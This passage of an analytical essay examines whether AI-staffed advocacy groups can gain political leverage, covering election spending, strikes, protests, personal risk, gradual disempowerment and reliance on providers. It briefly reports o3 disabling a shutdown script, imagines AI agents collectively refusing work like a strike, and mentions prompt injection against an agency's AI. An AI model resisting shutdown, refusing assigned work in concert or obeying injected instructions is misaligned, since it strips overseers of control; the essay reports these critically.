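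AI staff would not close the spending gap between an advocacy organization and wealthy opponents. If agents replaced ten researchers who cost $100,000 each, the organization would save $1 million a year, less than 2 percent of what the crypto industry spent on one Senate race. Its opponents could make the same savings. They can also spend heavily outside elections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in three months, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

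Smaller races are more realistic targets. The Guardrails Alliance, a self-described group of workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against a Republican candidate for the House in North Carolina, and she lost. A state legislative primary can cost much less. A few hundred thousand dollars might be enough to credibly threaten a legislator who chairs the committee that oversees our benefits agency.

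The organization could seek that money from a wealthy person who believes in the cause. Lawyers who represent benefits applicants for a share of what they recover might also contribute, because written reasons make appeals easier to win. AI agents could ask thousands of people for small donations, or run a business and spend the profits, though they would be competing with every other business that uses AI. US law forbids foundations, which paid for much of the staff-run advocacy that Skocpol describes, to fund election spending. A tax-exempt charity may not support or oppose candidates either, so a charity that monitored the agency would have to leave this work to a separate organization.

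Any large donor can also stop giving. Brockman decided against a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future and told OpenAI's staff that the subject had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In 2024 the investor Ron Conway said he would stop funding Fairshake because it had opposed Brown. A rights group that relied on one donor could lose its leverage because of a disagreement about one candidate. If the lawyers funded the group in our example, it might keep fighting for written reasons but lose interest in a reform that let applicants appeal without a lawyer.

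The law limits how directly anyone can use campaign money as leverage. An organization may announce that it will spend money against legislators who weaken a right, but offering money for a particular vote is bribery. AI agents that negotiated with hundreds of legislators at once would need close supervision to avoid offering bribes.

### Why strikes work

Workers have structural power when production stops or slows because they withdraw their labour. It depends on how much the employer loses each day and how easily it can get the work done without them. A simple estimate of the loss is:

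**Daily output × days × share of the work that nobody else can do**

A hypothetical company produces $1 million worth of goods a day, and its workers strike for 30 days over a demand that would cost $10 million to meet.

| Share of the work that substitutes cover | Calculation | Employer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million × 30 × 1 | $30 million |
| 80% | $1 million × 30 × 0.2 | $6 million |
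| 95% | $1 million × 30 × 0.05 | $1.5 million |

The employer has a financial reason to accept the demand only in the first case. The workers lose the same amount however well the company copes. If 500 people each give up $200 a day for 30 days, they lose $3 million, which is a tenth of the employer's loss in the first case and twice its loss in the last.

The formula is incomplete because it omits the wages the employer saves and the price of substitutes. A factory may make up lost output later or sell from stock, but an airline can't later sell seats on flights it didn't operate. Machines that do the strikers' work raise the share covered, which is why many people expect automation to weaken workers' leverage.

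Strikes also have legal limits. American law has protected most private-sector workers' right to strike since 1935, but it generally forbids unions to strike against one company to pressure another. Most US states prohibit strikes by public employees, so our benefits agency's caseworkers might break the law by walking out. Some public employees strike anyway. In 2018, teachers across West Virginia stopped work for nine school days, although the state considered this illegal, and won a 5 percent raise.

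### Two strikes over automation

In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers at ports on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for higher pay and limits on automation. Shipping companies could not easily send so much cargo through other ports, and the strike lasted only three days. Employers agreed to raise wages by about 62 percent over six years, and the union suspended the strike while the two sides negotiated over automation. The final contract, which members ratified in February 2025, kept a ban on fully automated equipment and tied new semi-automated equipment to job protections. The Biden administration had also pressed the employers to improve their offer, and Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side on automation.

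Video game performers were on strike for much longer, almost eleven months. They walked out in July 2024, mainly to gain control over AI copies of their voices and movements, and their union suspended the strike in June 2025. Companies could keep making games in the meantime because the strike exempted many games already in production and some studios could hire non-union performers. The new contract requires companies to get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them and to disclose how they use the replicas. Performers can also withdraw consent for new material during a future strike, so that a company cannot use a striker's own replica to replace them.

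The performers won real concessions from a weaker position, so a strike can succeed even when little of the work is irreplaceable. But such a strike takes longer and costs the strikers more. They have to trust one another to stay out for months, and an organization without members has nobody it can ask to do that.

### Whether AI agents could strike

AI systems can already stop work in ways that look a little like a strike, but different people or systems make the decision.

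| What happens | Who decides | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| A model refuses a task | The model, within limits its developer set through training and rules | Reword the request, use another model or ask a person |
| A provider withdraws its service | The company's executives, sometimes under orders from a government | Negotiate, sue or move to another provider |
| Workers strike | The workers, usually by a vote | Negotiate, hire substitutes or wait |

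Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons, and a model may also refuse because it judges a request harmful. These refusals usually have little effect. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, but those users could immediately start a new conversation. Such a refusal can prevent one harmful act, but it doesn't pressure anyone to change a policy if another model will do the job.

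A provider can do much more by withdrawing its services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft thus penalized a customer over a right to privacy, but people had pressed it to act first, including reporters and employees who had protested against its military contracts. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, so the unit had a substitute.

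To strike, AI agents would have to agree on a demand, refuse to work until somebody met it, and then return to work. Copies of one model might all refuse the same task without communicating, because they share the same training, but that alone would not be a strike. If a government relied on that model, the refusals could still cause serious disruption for a while. Employers cannot change what human strikers want, but the model's developer could, and would probably treat the refusals as a fault and retrain the model or restore an earlier version. Customers could also switch to another model.

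AI agents do not give up wages when they refuse to work, so a refusal would not show how much they cared. There is some evidence that models can resist their operators, but it does not suggest that they would strike. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, apparently so that it could keep working until it finished its tasks.

Even agents that could strike would have leverage only over those who need their work. The agents in our example work for the advocacy organization, and the benefits agency would be glad if they stopped. They could first help the agency, perhaps by checking its letters for free, and then threaten to stop. But the agency could buy a similar service for very little, and applicants would bear most of the harm.

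If the agency instead used its own AI agents to decide claims, the advocacy group might try to get them to stop refusing claims without giving reasons, for instance by placing instructions in the documents they read. Security specialists call this prompt injection and treat it as an attack. A union organizer who asks employees to walk out has legal protection in many countries, but an organization that interfered with a government computer system could face prosecution, and the agency could stop the effort just by blocking the messages.

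If human caseworkers refused to send any rejection without written reasons, the director would have unfinished cases the next morning and could not quickly replace a trained workforce. The AI-staffed group could give the caseworkers' union its count of unexplained rejections and work out how much extra time writing proper reasons would take. The caseworkers would still have to decide whether the issue was worth risking their pay or their jobs.

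## Street protest and personal risk

Street protests put pressure on governments in several ways, and not all of them depend on a crowd. An organization without members might therefore exert some of the same pressure, even though it seems unable to hold a protest without people.

| What a protest does | Why the target might give way | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how many people care, and how much | Officials expect the protesters to vote | People whom officials can count |
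| Disrupts | Traffic, trade or an office's work stops until the protest ends | People in the way |
| Draws attention | Voters, donors or foreign governments hear about the issue | An audience, which a report or film can also reach |
| Builds later voting and organizing | People who meet at the protest go on to campaign together | People who can meet again |
| Makes repression costly | Police or soldiers may refuse to hurt the crowd, and the public may be outraged if they obey | People at risk, and people carrying out the orders |

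An AI-staffed organization can attract attention without a crowd. Its agents could also disrupt an office by jamming the phone lines or website, but that is a crime in many countries and would hurt people who rely on the office's services.

### What politicians see in a crowd

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested which features of a protest influence politicians. They showed 269 Belgian politicians, including 12 ministers and six party leaders, two fictional television reports about a march for better treatment of asylum seekers. The reports varied in the size of the march (about 500 people or more than 5,000) and in whether the marchers shared one demand or had several, stayed peaceful or broke shop windows, and planned another protest. The politicians then rated how much the march interested them, how much they agreed with it and how likely they were to act on it.

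Large crowds and united crowds raised all three ratings by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Peaceful behaviour raised only the agreement rating. A march with all four favourable features scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none. The politicians' existing views mattered far more, with predicted agreement ranging from 2.39 for the least sympathetic kind of politician to 8.59 for the most sympathetic.

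The experiment did not test personal risk. Planning another protest had little effect, which seems to count against the idea that officials look for costly signals, but marching again next week is a much smaller sacrifice than risking arrest. The politicians also knew that the marches were fictional, and the experiment measured only what they said they would do.

A crowd is harder to fake than a pile of letters because reporters, police and residents can all check whether 5,000 people were in the street. An AI-generated film of a march that never happened might still briefly impress a politician.

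### Attention and later organizing

Attention alone seems to achieve little. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) identified 14 waves of American protest from 2017 to 2022, on issues such as gun control, immigration and the environment. They compared opinions, voting intentions and legislation before and after each wave began, and between places with larger and smaller protests. The protests generated a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on almost everything else they measured.

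The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. The protests increased support for the Democratic Party and led legislators to do more about racial issues. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that rule-breaking protests achieve more than orderly ones, but one case is weak evidence for a general pattern.

Protests may have more effect when the people who attend keep working together. On April 15, 2009, the US tax deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Conservative areas probably had larger rallies anyway, so simply comparing crowd sizes would exaggerate the rallies' effect. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared counties where it rained that day with counties that stayed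 dry, allowing for how often it rains there in April. Rain cut attendance by about half.

Counties that were dry on the day of the 2009 rallies had more local Tea Party organizers a year later, and their residents had given more to a Tea Party campaign committee. Dry weather in 2009 also roughly doubled attendance at the 2010 rallies. Madestam and colleagues estimate that each additional 0.1 percent of the population at a rally raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 House elections by 1.9 percentage points, so a dry day raised it by about 1.6 points. Democratic members of Congress from dry districts were about 9 points more likely to retire.

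To check whether chance could explain these results, the researchers repeated the calculations using rainfall on hundreds of other April days between 1980 and 2008. About 9 percent of those days produced an effect on the Republican vote share at least as large, in either direction. For all the outcomes combined, the figure was 2.9 percent, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the result for votes alone. Rain may also have made the rallies shorter or gloomier, so the estimated effect of each protester is less certain than the effect of a dry day.

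The results fit poorly with Lohmann's model, in which leaders learn about public opinion from the size of a protest. Rain is unrelated to what voters want, so any false impression it created should have faded as legislators got better information. Madestam and colleagues found no sign that the effect on legislators' votes faded. They think people at the rallies met, influenced one another and formed local groups. AI agents could book the park and send reminders, but this process needs people who live near each other.

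Even the reminders could backfire. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some university students in Hong Kong how many fellow students planned to join a pro-democracy march. Those who learned that more people were going than they had expected became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed. This is the reverse of the collective action problem that Chilton and Versteeg describe, in which people stay home because they doubt that others will come. But the march was fairly safe, and large numbers probably reassure people more when a protest is dangerous. In a follow-up experiment, researchers paid students to attend a march in 2017 and count the crowd. These students were more likely to protest again a year later, but only if enough people in their social circle had also been offered payment.

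The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that a large crowd is weaker evidence of organizing ability than it once was. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and a sound system. An official who saw the crowd could infer that its organizers could also run a boycott or register voters. In 2013, protesters used social media to fill Gezi Park in Istanbul within days, but they had no agreed way to choose negotiators or change tactics. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), an earlier version of Gethin and Pons's paper, mentions similar doubts about spontaneous movements that lack stable leaders.

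AI agents could make crowds even easier to summon, so a crowd would be weaker evidence of an organization behind it. The agents could also do much of the practical work that Tufekci thinks is missing from movements that form this easily. But if a governor offers the protesters half of what they want, somebody has to decide whether to accept, and the protesters will go home only if they regard that decision as their own.

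### Nonviolent campaigns and the 3.5 percent rule

Protest movements sometimes try to bring down a government. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, but only 26 percent of the violent ones did. According to Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, protests threaten leaders directly, because a population that does not comply is hard to govern, and indirectly, because the leaders' allies may abandon them.

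Police officers and soldiers are the people whose refusal to cooperate matters most. In Manila in 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos sent marines in armoured vehicles against a rebel army camp. Civilians, including nuns, blocked the road, and the marines did not drive through them. Marcos fled the country two days later. *Pillars of Protest*, a report from Norway's development agency, Norad, concludes that broad coalitions are more likely to cause such defections, partly because they include people with social ties to the elite. An officer may hesitate to fire on a crowd that could include a cousin or a former teacher, but would not have that reason to hesitate before shutting down an AI-staffed organization's server.

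The political scientist Erica Chenoweth is also known for the "3.5 percent rule", the claim that no government has withstood a challenge in which at least 3.5 percent of its population took part at the peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimated that between 2 million and 4.8 million people, or about 0.6 to 1.4 percent of the population, joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on June 14, 2025, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

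*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the 3.5 percent figure as a tendency in past cases, not a law. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it, and an uprising in Bahrain failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. In a passage quoted by the Commons Library, Chenoweth says that a large crowd is usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much wider support behind it. An organization that used some shortcut to get 3.5 percent of the population into the streets might therefore lack the support that helped earlier movements win.

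Few of the security forces who faced Bahrain's protesters had relatives among them, which helps explain why the protests failed. The government had recruited many of its police abroad and largely kept the country's Shia majority, who made up most of the protesters, out of the security forces. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces.

Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) criticizes the rule for relying on accounts of very different movements, written in different periods and languages. It also asks under what conditions so many people can protest peacefully. If only weak governments allow such crowds to gather, the crowd is partly a symptom of the government's weakness. According to the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*, Alexei Anisin argues that the underlying data omit failed nonviolent uprisings, successful violent revolutions, and the part that stones and burning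 cars played in some revolutions. Chenoweth and a colleague have since expanded and corrected the data.

Mass protest may also have become less effective. *Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) studies transitions to democracy from 1900 to 2019 and finds that mass mobilization made them more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s. It cites Chenoweth's estimate that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from over 65 percent in the 1990s to 34 percent after 2010. Changes in the movements, where they arose or how often governments used repression do not explain the pattern.

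These studies are about attempts to change a regime or remove its leader, so they reveal little about whether a protest could make our benefits agency give written reasons. Chenoweth also told Krugman, in *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, that asking whether protests matter is slightly different from asking whether civil resistance matters. Civil resistance includes strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey as well as marches. A recent American case combined several of these with lawsuits.

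### Minneapolis in early 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration began a large immigration operation in Minneapolis and Saint Paul, which eventually involved about 3,000 federal agents. On January 7, 2026, an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, a local woman, in her car. On January 24 Border Patrol agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. On February 12 Tom Homan, the White House official by then in charge of the operation, announced that it was ending.

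Residents who opposed the operation followed agents around the city, blew whistles to warn neighbours and recorded arrests on their phones. On January 23 unions, clergy and community groups held a day without work, school or shopping. Hundreds of businesses closed, tens of thousands of people marched in dangerously cold weather, and police arrested about 100 clergy at the airport. Meanwhile the state and the two cities sued to stop the operation, civil liberties lawyers sued to protect protesters and observers, and people in detention sued for their release.

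The lawsuits freed many individuals but did not stop the operation. On January 16 a federal judge barred agents from arresting or pepper-spraying peaceful protesters and observers, but an appeals court suspended the order within a week. On January 31 the same judge refused to halt the operation. Judge Schiltz's list of violated orders shows that even people who won in court could not rely on the government to obey.

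The work stoppage put pressure on local employers, but it could not directly hurt its target, the federal government, which loses almost nothing when a Minneapolis restaurant closes for a day. On January 25, the heads of more than 60 Minnesota companies published a letter calling for de-escalation. The letter came two days after the stoppage and one day after Pretti's death, so the timing does not show which event prompted it.

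The videos of Pretti's death are the most plausible cause of the government's change of course. Officials had portrayed him as a threat to the agents, but bystanders' recordings showed him holding a phone. Within days the president spoke to Minnesota's governor, and Homan replaced the Border Patrol commander who had led the operation. In early February Homan withdrew 700 officers.

Bystanders had filmed Good's death too, and the administration responded by sending more agents. But by late January, protests had grown, some Republicans were calling for an investigation, and Senate Democrats were refusing to fund the Department of Homeland Security without new limits on its agents. Homan attributed the withdrawal to the operation's success and better cooperation from local jails. The videos probably determined when the government changed course. Months of organizing ensured that witnesses were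 present and that politicians had a reason to care, though nobody can say how much the videos and the organizing each contributed.

An AI-staffed organization could have helped, for instance by comparing videos from different angles and preparing release petitions for lawyers to file. But it could not have closed a shop or stood on the pavement with a phone. It could have installed cameras, but those could not have knocked on neighbours' doors, and the public would not have been outraged if agents had broken one.

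### Why personal risk is hard to imitate

Disabled Americans once took personal risks to enforce a right similar to the one in our benefits example. A 1973 law known as Section 504 banned discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money, but the government did not issue the regulations needed to enforce it. In 1976 a federal judge ruled that it had to issue them but set no deadline. In April 1977 more than 100 disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal office in San Francisco and stayed for over three weeks, some without the medicine, equipment or personal care they normally relied on. The responsible cabinet secretary, Joseph Califano, had said he needed more time to review the regulations, but he signed them on April 28.

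He might have signed them eventually without the sit-in, perhaps in a weaker form. But the lawsuit alone had not gotten the right enforced, and officials could hardly doubt that people who were endangering their health cared about the result.

A wealthy sponsor can pay for a thousand letters, but can't produce a thousand arrests without that many people to be arrested. The size of a donation is also hard to interpret, because $10,000 may be someone's life savings or a trivial sum, depending on the donor. A week in jail takes the same amount of time from everyone, though it does more harm to someone with young children or an insecure job.

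An AI agent cannot be jailed or injured, and its operator can cheaply replace it with a copy. Nobody knows how to tell whether shutting down an AI agent harms it. Even if shutdown did harm it, an official who knew that the organization could restart the agent the next day would probably not see the shutdown as a sacrifice.

The organization could try to persuade outsiders to take risks, but agreeing with a cause is usually not enough to make people do so. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited hundreds of mostly white students to register Black voters and teach in Mississippi. Three civil rights workers were murdered there as the project was starting. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the volunteers who went with those who had been accepted but withdrew. Both groups strongly supported the cause, but those who went belonged to more organizations and had closer ties to other volunteers.

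An AI-staffed organization can still risk its money, property or reputation, and some audiences would accept that as evidence of commitment.

| Audience | What the organization could stake | Would it be convincing? |
|---|---|---|
| A judge asked for a temporary order | A bond that compensates the defendant if the order proves wrong | Yes, federal courts already use such bonds |
| A newspaper editor | A deposit that it loses for each false finding | Probably, if someone independent judges the errors |
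| A company | A fund reserved for lawsuits against it | Yes, if fighting them would cost more than complying |
| A legislator | Money reserved for the next campaign | As a threat of hostile advertising, but not as evidence of public support |
| People deciding whether to protest | A fund for bail, lawyers and lost wages | Partly, because it lowers their risk but does not share it |
| Police officers and soldiers | Nothing that would make them hesitate to use force | No |

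Money can be a stronger commitment than a promise from people, who may get tired or change their minds. The group in the benefits example could give $2 million to an independent trustee, who would have to spend it on applicants' appeals until the agency started giving written reasons. The appeals would continue even if the group lost interest, though the agency could still wait for the money to run out.

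Reputation is less reliable, because an organization that can easily reappear under a new name loses little when its old name is disgraced. Officials therefore have reason to distrust any newcomer. An organization has a real reputation to lose only after years of accurate work, or if starting again would be hard. Human directors could also take personal risks, for example by going to jail rather than obeying an order to reveal a confidential source. That might impress a judge or a reporter, but a few directors cannot show that thousands of people care.

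Many campaigns do not need anyone to take such risks. The Belgian politicians responded to numbers and unity, and a legislator can learn that a group has 20,000 voters without any of them risking arrest. Personal risk matters more when people want to make soldiers hesitate, encourage frightened neighbours to join them, or shame a government prepared to use force.

### If states need their citizens less

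People have leverage over a state partly because it needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken this dependence even if nobody intends it to. Governments have relied on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the military, which gave rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. A government would then lose less revenue by neglecting or repressing its people.

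AI could also make governments less dependent on people to enforce their rule. Today, a government that antagonizes its police and soldiers, or does too much harm to their communities, risks having them refuse orders or let others overthrow it. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce both dangers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Elections could continue, but officials would have less reason to fear how people might respond if the results were ignored.

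They compare this future to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These states do not need to tax their people heavily and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the same comparison but wrongly state that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services while allowing little political opposition. These two countries suggest that people could be comfortable in an automated economy and still have little power.

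Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models, and want governments to adopt it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could replace lost revenue but would not restore citizens' leverage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government collected and distributed the wealth AI produced, citizens would depend on the state more than the state depended on them.

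Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross replies that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, after many governments took control of their oil industries. If Ross is right, people who do not yet have secure political rights face the greatest danger, and countries with strong democratic institutions might keep those institutions.

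Retired people are another counterexample. Most no longer work or serve in the military, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Citizens can therefore have leverage without being economically useful. One reply, based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that pensioners live alongside workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation the state still needs. No country has yet tested whether elections would protect people if the state needed almost nobody's cooperation.

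Kulveit and colleagues also consider the objection that the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check. They answer that influence can spread harm as easily as prevent it, for instance when companies use growing profits to lobby for weaker rules. This shows only that these checks can fail. Citizens might own a share of the AI systems, or use AI to watch the government more closely. The argument also requires AI to replace far more human work than it has so far, including much of the work of police and soldiers. The decline in successful protest that Dahl and colleagues describe does not support their argument, because it began before AI could have replaced much of this work.

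If Kulveit and colleagues are right, membership organizations have the most to lose. Strikes would cost employers less, and protesters could no longer hope that the forces sent against them would refuse orders. Memberless groups never had these forms of leverage, so the gap between the two would narrow. But memberless groups would not become stronger, because the judges, reporters and legislators they rely on would also have less power over a government that did not need its citizens. Leverage would shift towards whoever supplied what the government still needed, such as chips, electricity and AI models.

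Our benefits agency could reach part of this situation early by replacing its caseworkers with AI. Nobody inside the agency could then refuse to send a rejection that gave no reasons, and the AI-staffed group would lose the union as a possible ally. Applicants could still sue, and the governor would still have to face voters, but applicants would have to win without the threat of a staff walkout.

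## What an AI-staffed organization still needs from people and suppliers

An advocacy group staffed by AI depends on the company that supplies its models, as does an agency that replaces its caseworkers with AI. The group has no wages to pay or members to keep happy, but it needs money, clients, lawyers and several commercial services, and an opponent can try to cut off any of them.

| What the group needs | What stops without it | Possible replacement |
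|---|---|---|
| Donors | Payments for models, hosting and lawyers | Other donors, or a business that the agents run |
| Volunteers | Site visits and hand checks of the agents' work | Paid workers |
| Clients, such as rejected applicants | Lawsuits that need an injured person, and evidence that nobody has published | Only other clients |
| Lawyers and directors | Court filings and, eventually, the group's legal existence | Other qualified people |
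| Access to AI models | Nearly all the daily work | Another provider, or a model on the group's own computers |
| Web hosting | The website and its published evidence | Another host |
| Bank and payment accounts | Both income and spending | Another bank, if one will take the group |

WikiLeaks lost several of these services at once. After it began publishing US diplomatic cables in late 2010, Amazon stopped hosting its site, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations. Supporters soon put copies of the site on more than a thousand other servers, but the lost donations were harder to replace. In October 2011 WikiLeaks said the payment blockade had cost it 95 percent of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to raise funds.

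In 2020 the Indian government accused Amnesty International India of breaking foreign funding rules and froze its bank accounts. Amnesty called the freeze a reprisal, laid off its Indian staff and stopped work there. AI agents might keep working longer on computing time the group had already bought, but they could not pay a lawyer to challenge the freeze.

### Asking people for help

AI Digest's AI Village is a public experiment that gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a shared goal. In 2025, four agents spent about two hours a day for 30 days raising money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they brought in $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. One agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, set up the first donation page, wrote most of the tweets and sent out a press release.

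In an open chat, some spectators gave the agents useful advice, while others asked for games and cat videos. Spectators were also the main source of donations, so the total raised partly reflects curiosity about AI.

AI Digest repeated the fundraiser in 2026, this time for Doctors Without Borders and with much more capable models. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports a final total of $510. The agents made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but fewer people followed their work. AI Digest had closed the chat to humans, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agent running Twitter attracted barely ten followers, compared with hundreds for its predecessor.

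The agents also needed approval before sending any unsolicited message to a human, a restriction that would severely hamper most campaigns. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), explained this rule and said that several requests were still waiting. The agents aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents instead. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, a single Claude model wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

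Although two fundraisers under different rules cannot establish a trend, better models did not make up for a smaller audience. The agents could already produce plenty of campaign material, but they lacked people with a reason to read it.

The agents have also organized two events in San Francisco. In June 2025 they hoped to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written, and 23 came. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a lot of human help. AI Digest told the agents to stop looking for a venue and pick a park, and it provided someone to livestream the event. A volunteer who had answered one of the agents' tweets read the story aloud.

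For an event in June 2026, AI Digest gave a newer group of agents an experienced organizer, who signed the venue's rental agreement, did the shopping and ran the evening. More than 70 people said they would come, but only 15 did. These figures come from AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), an AI-written summary that may contain errors. A protest would require more of people than a free party but would also give them a cause, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many protesters AI agents could attract.

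### Paying people to turn up

An organization that cannot persuade people to show up could pay them to. On RentAHuman, a site that opened in February 2026, people list their skills and location, and AI agents assign them physical tasks and pay them in cryptocurrency. The Decoder suspected the site was a joke (*A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*), and a reporter spent two days looking for work there and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Semafor reports that the site has more than 11,000 job ads, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. On the website of its investor, Y Combinator, RentAHuman mentions live projects such as an AI-managed laundromat. Neither Semafor nor RentAHuman's description shows how many of the advertised jobs people have completed.

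Hired help is most useful to an advocacy group when the worker's motive does not matter. A person paid $30 to photograph the locked door of a benefits office produces the same evidence as a volunteer. Motive matters at a protest, because officials want to know why people came. Suppose a typical person would need $60 to make up for the time and trouble of giving up an evening. If a sponsor pays $75, even people who do not care about the issue gain $15 by attending. A crowd of 500 would cost $37,500, and an official who knew about the payments would learn only that the sponsor could afford them. The official might also start to doubt the unpaid attendees, as New Orleans officials had reason to do after a contractor sent actors to the power plant hearings.

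A group could still use money to help people who already care, such as by openly covering bus fares or lost wages so that poorer supporters can attend events. Payment may even create some commitment, as it did among the Hong Kong students whose friends had also been offered money to march. That effect may not extend to strangers hired through a website, because they have no shared social circle.

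### Giving agents to people who are already organized

AI agents could instead do staff work for groups that already have committed people. The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents under authoritarian governments, runs an "Agent Camp" that teaches activists to use personal AI agents for research, planning and building software. The foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) claims that activists can now do in minutes or hours, for $10 or $100, work that once took weeks or months and cost $10,000 or $100,000. It also describes a hypothetical pro-democracy group in Turkey with 20 employees, whose AI system would draft the annual report from meeting transcripts and weekly updates.

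The foundation is promoting its own programme, and its article gives no case in which the agents helped make a government back down. The article does offer a plausible answer to the objection that governments can use AI too. Autocrats already employ publicists, designers and investigators, while most dissident groups have none, so cheap staff work should help the dissidents more.

The gain should be especially large for big groups that are not organized, like the parents who did little to resist school closures during the pandemic. Agents could have helped them find one another, compare the rules in different districts and prepare for school board meetings. The parents themselves could then have filled the meetings and threatened to vote against the board.

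Members may also lose interest if agents do everything for them, much as people in the Peruvian communities left patrolling to the paid monitors. The lodges Skocpol studied produced capable citizens partly because members had to run the meetings themselves. A union might therefore let agents prepare a grievance while a member presents it to the employer.

### Who decides when AI systems have job titles

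Several organizations already present AI systems as staff or leaders. One is the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR), which campaigns on behalf of AI systems. *New Group Claims AI May Be Aware and Suffering* (Al-Sibai) reports that UFAIR says it consists of three humans and seven AIs, and that the AIs asked for it to exist. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) lists nine AIs among its leaders, including a chief technology officer, and says that the businessman Michael Samadi founded it after conversations with ChatGPT. Neither account explains who makes UFAIR's decisions, and the AIs' titles are weak evidence that they do, because a founder can give a chatbot any title.

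UFAIR's AIs ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but keep it available to developers for the time being. To continue after that, an AI leader that existed only in ChatGPT would need a person to move it to another service or model.

A small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced in 2025 that an AI would lead it. Channels TV reports that Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, would be the nominal leader, and that the AI would make decisions such as how to distribute resources among members but would not dictate their political activities. The party had not yet decided when or how to introduce the AI.

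Two small organizations that describe themselves as nonprofits explain more clearly what people still do. Frynds' *How It Works* says the group's human founder makes every final decision and approves everything the agents publish or send. E5 Enclave, which works in Miami's Liberty City neighbourhood, uses agents to find grants, draft applications and check facts. Its president writes in *The Agentic Nonprofit* (Armstead, 2026) that people authorize all spending and choose the programme's direction. He says the group filed more grant applications in three months than in its first year, but he does not say how many succeeded.

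These are the groups' own descriptions. E5 Enclave's rules leave some room for decisions without human review. According to its *What Is an Agentic Nonprofit?*, one agent gives each recommendation a confidence score. A score of 85 percent or more requires the chairman's review, but at 95 percent or more the agents can act within standing orders. Other agents check anything public, but the chairman may never see a mistaken recommendation that scores 95 percent or more.

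### Stopping or redirecting the whole staff

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order forced the company to disable both models for all its customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

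One of the AI Village agents ran on Fable 5 and missed the San Francisco event it had helped prepare. The event went ahead because the other agents ran on other models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An advocacy group whose agents all ran on Fable 5 would have lost all its staff that evening, even though the order concerned a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, not advocacy. A government that wanted to silence one group could order the group's AI provider to close just that group's account, which would attract much less attention.

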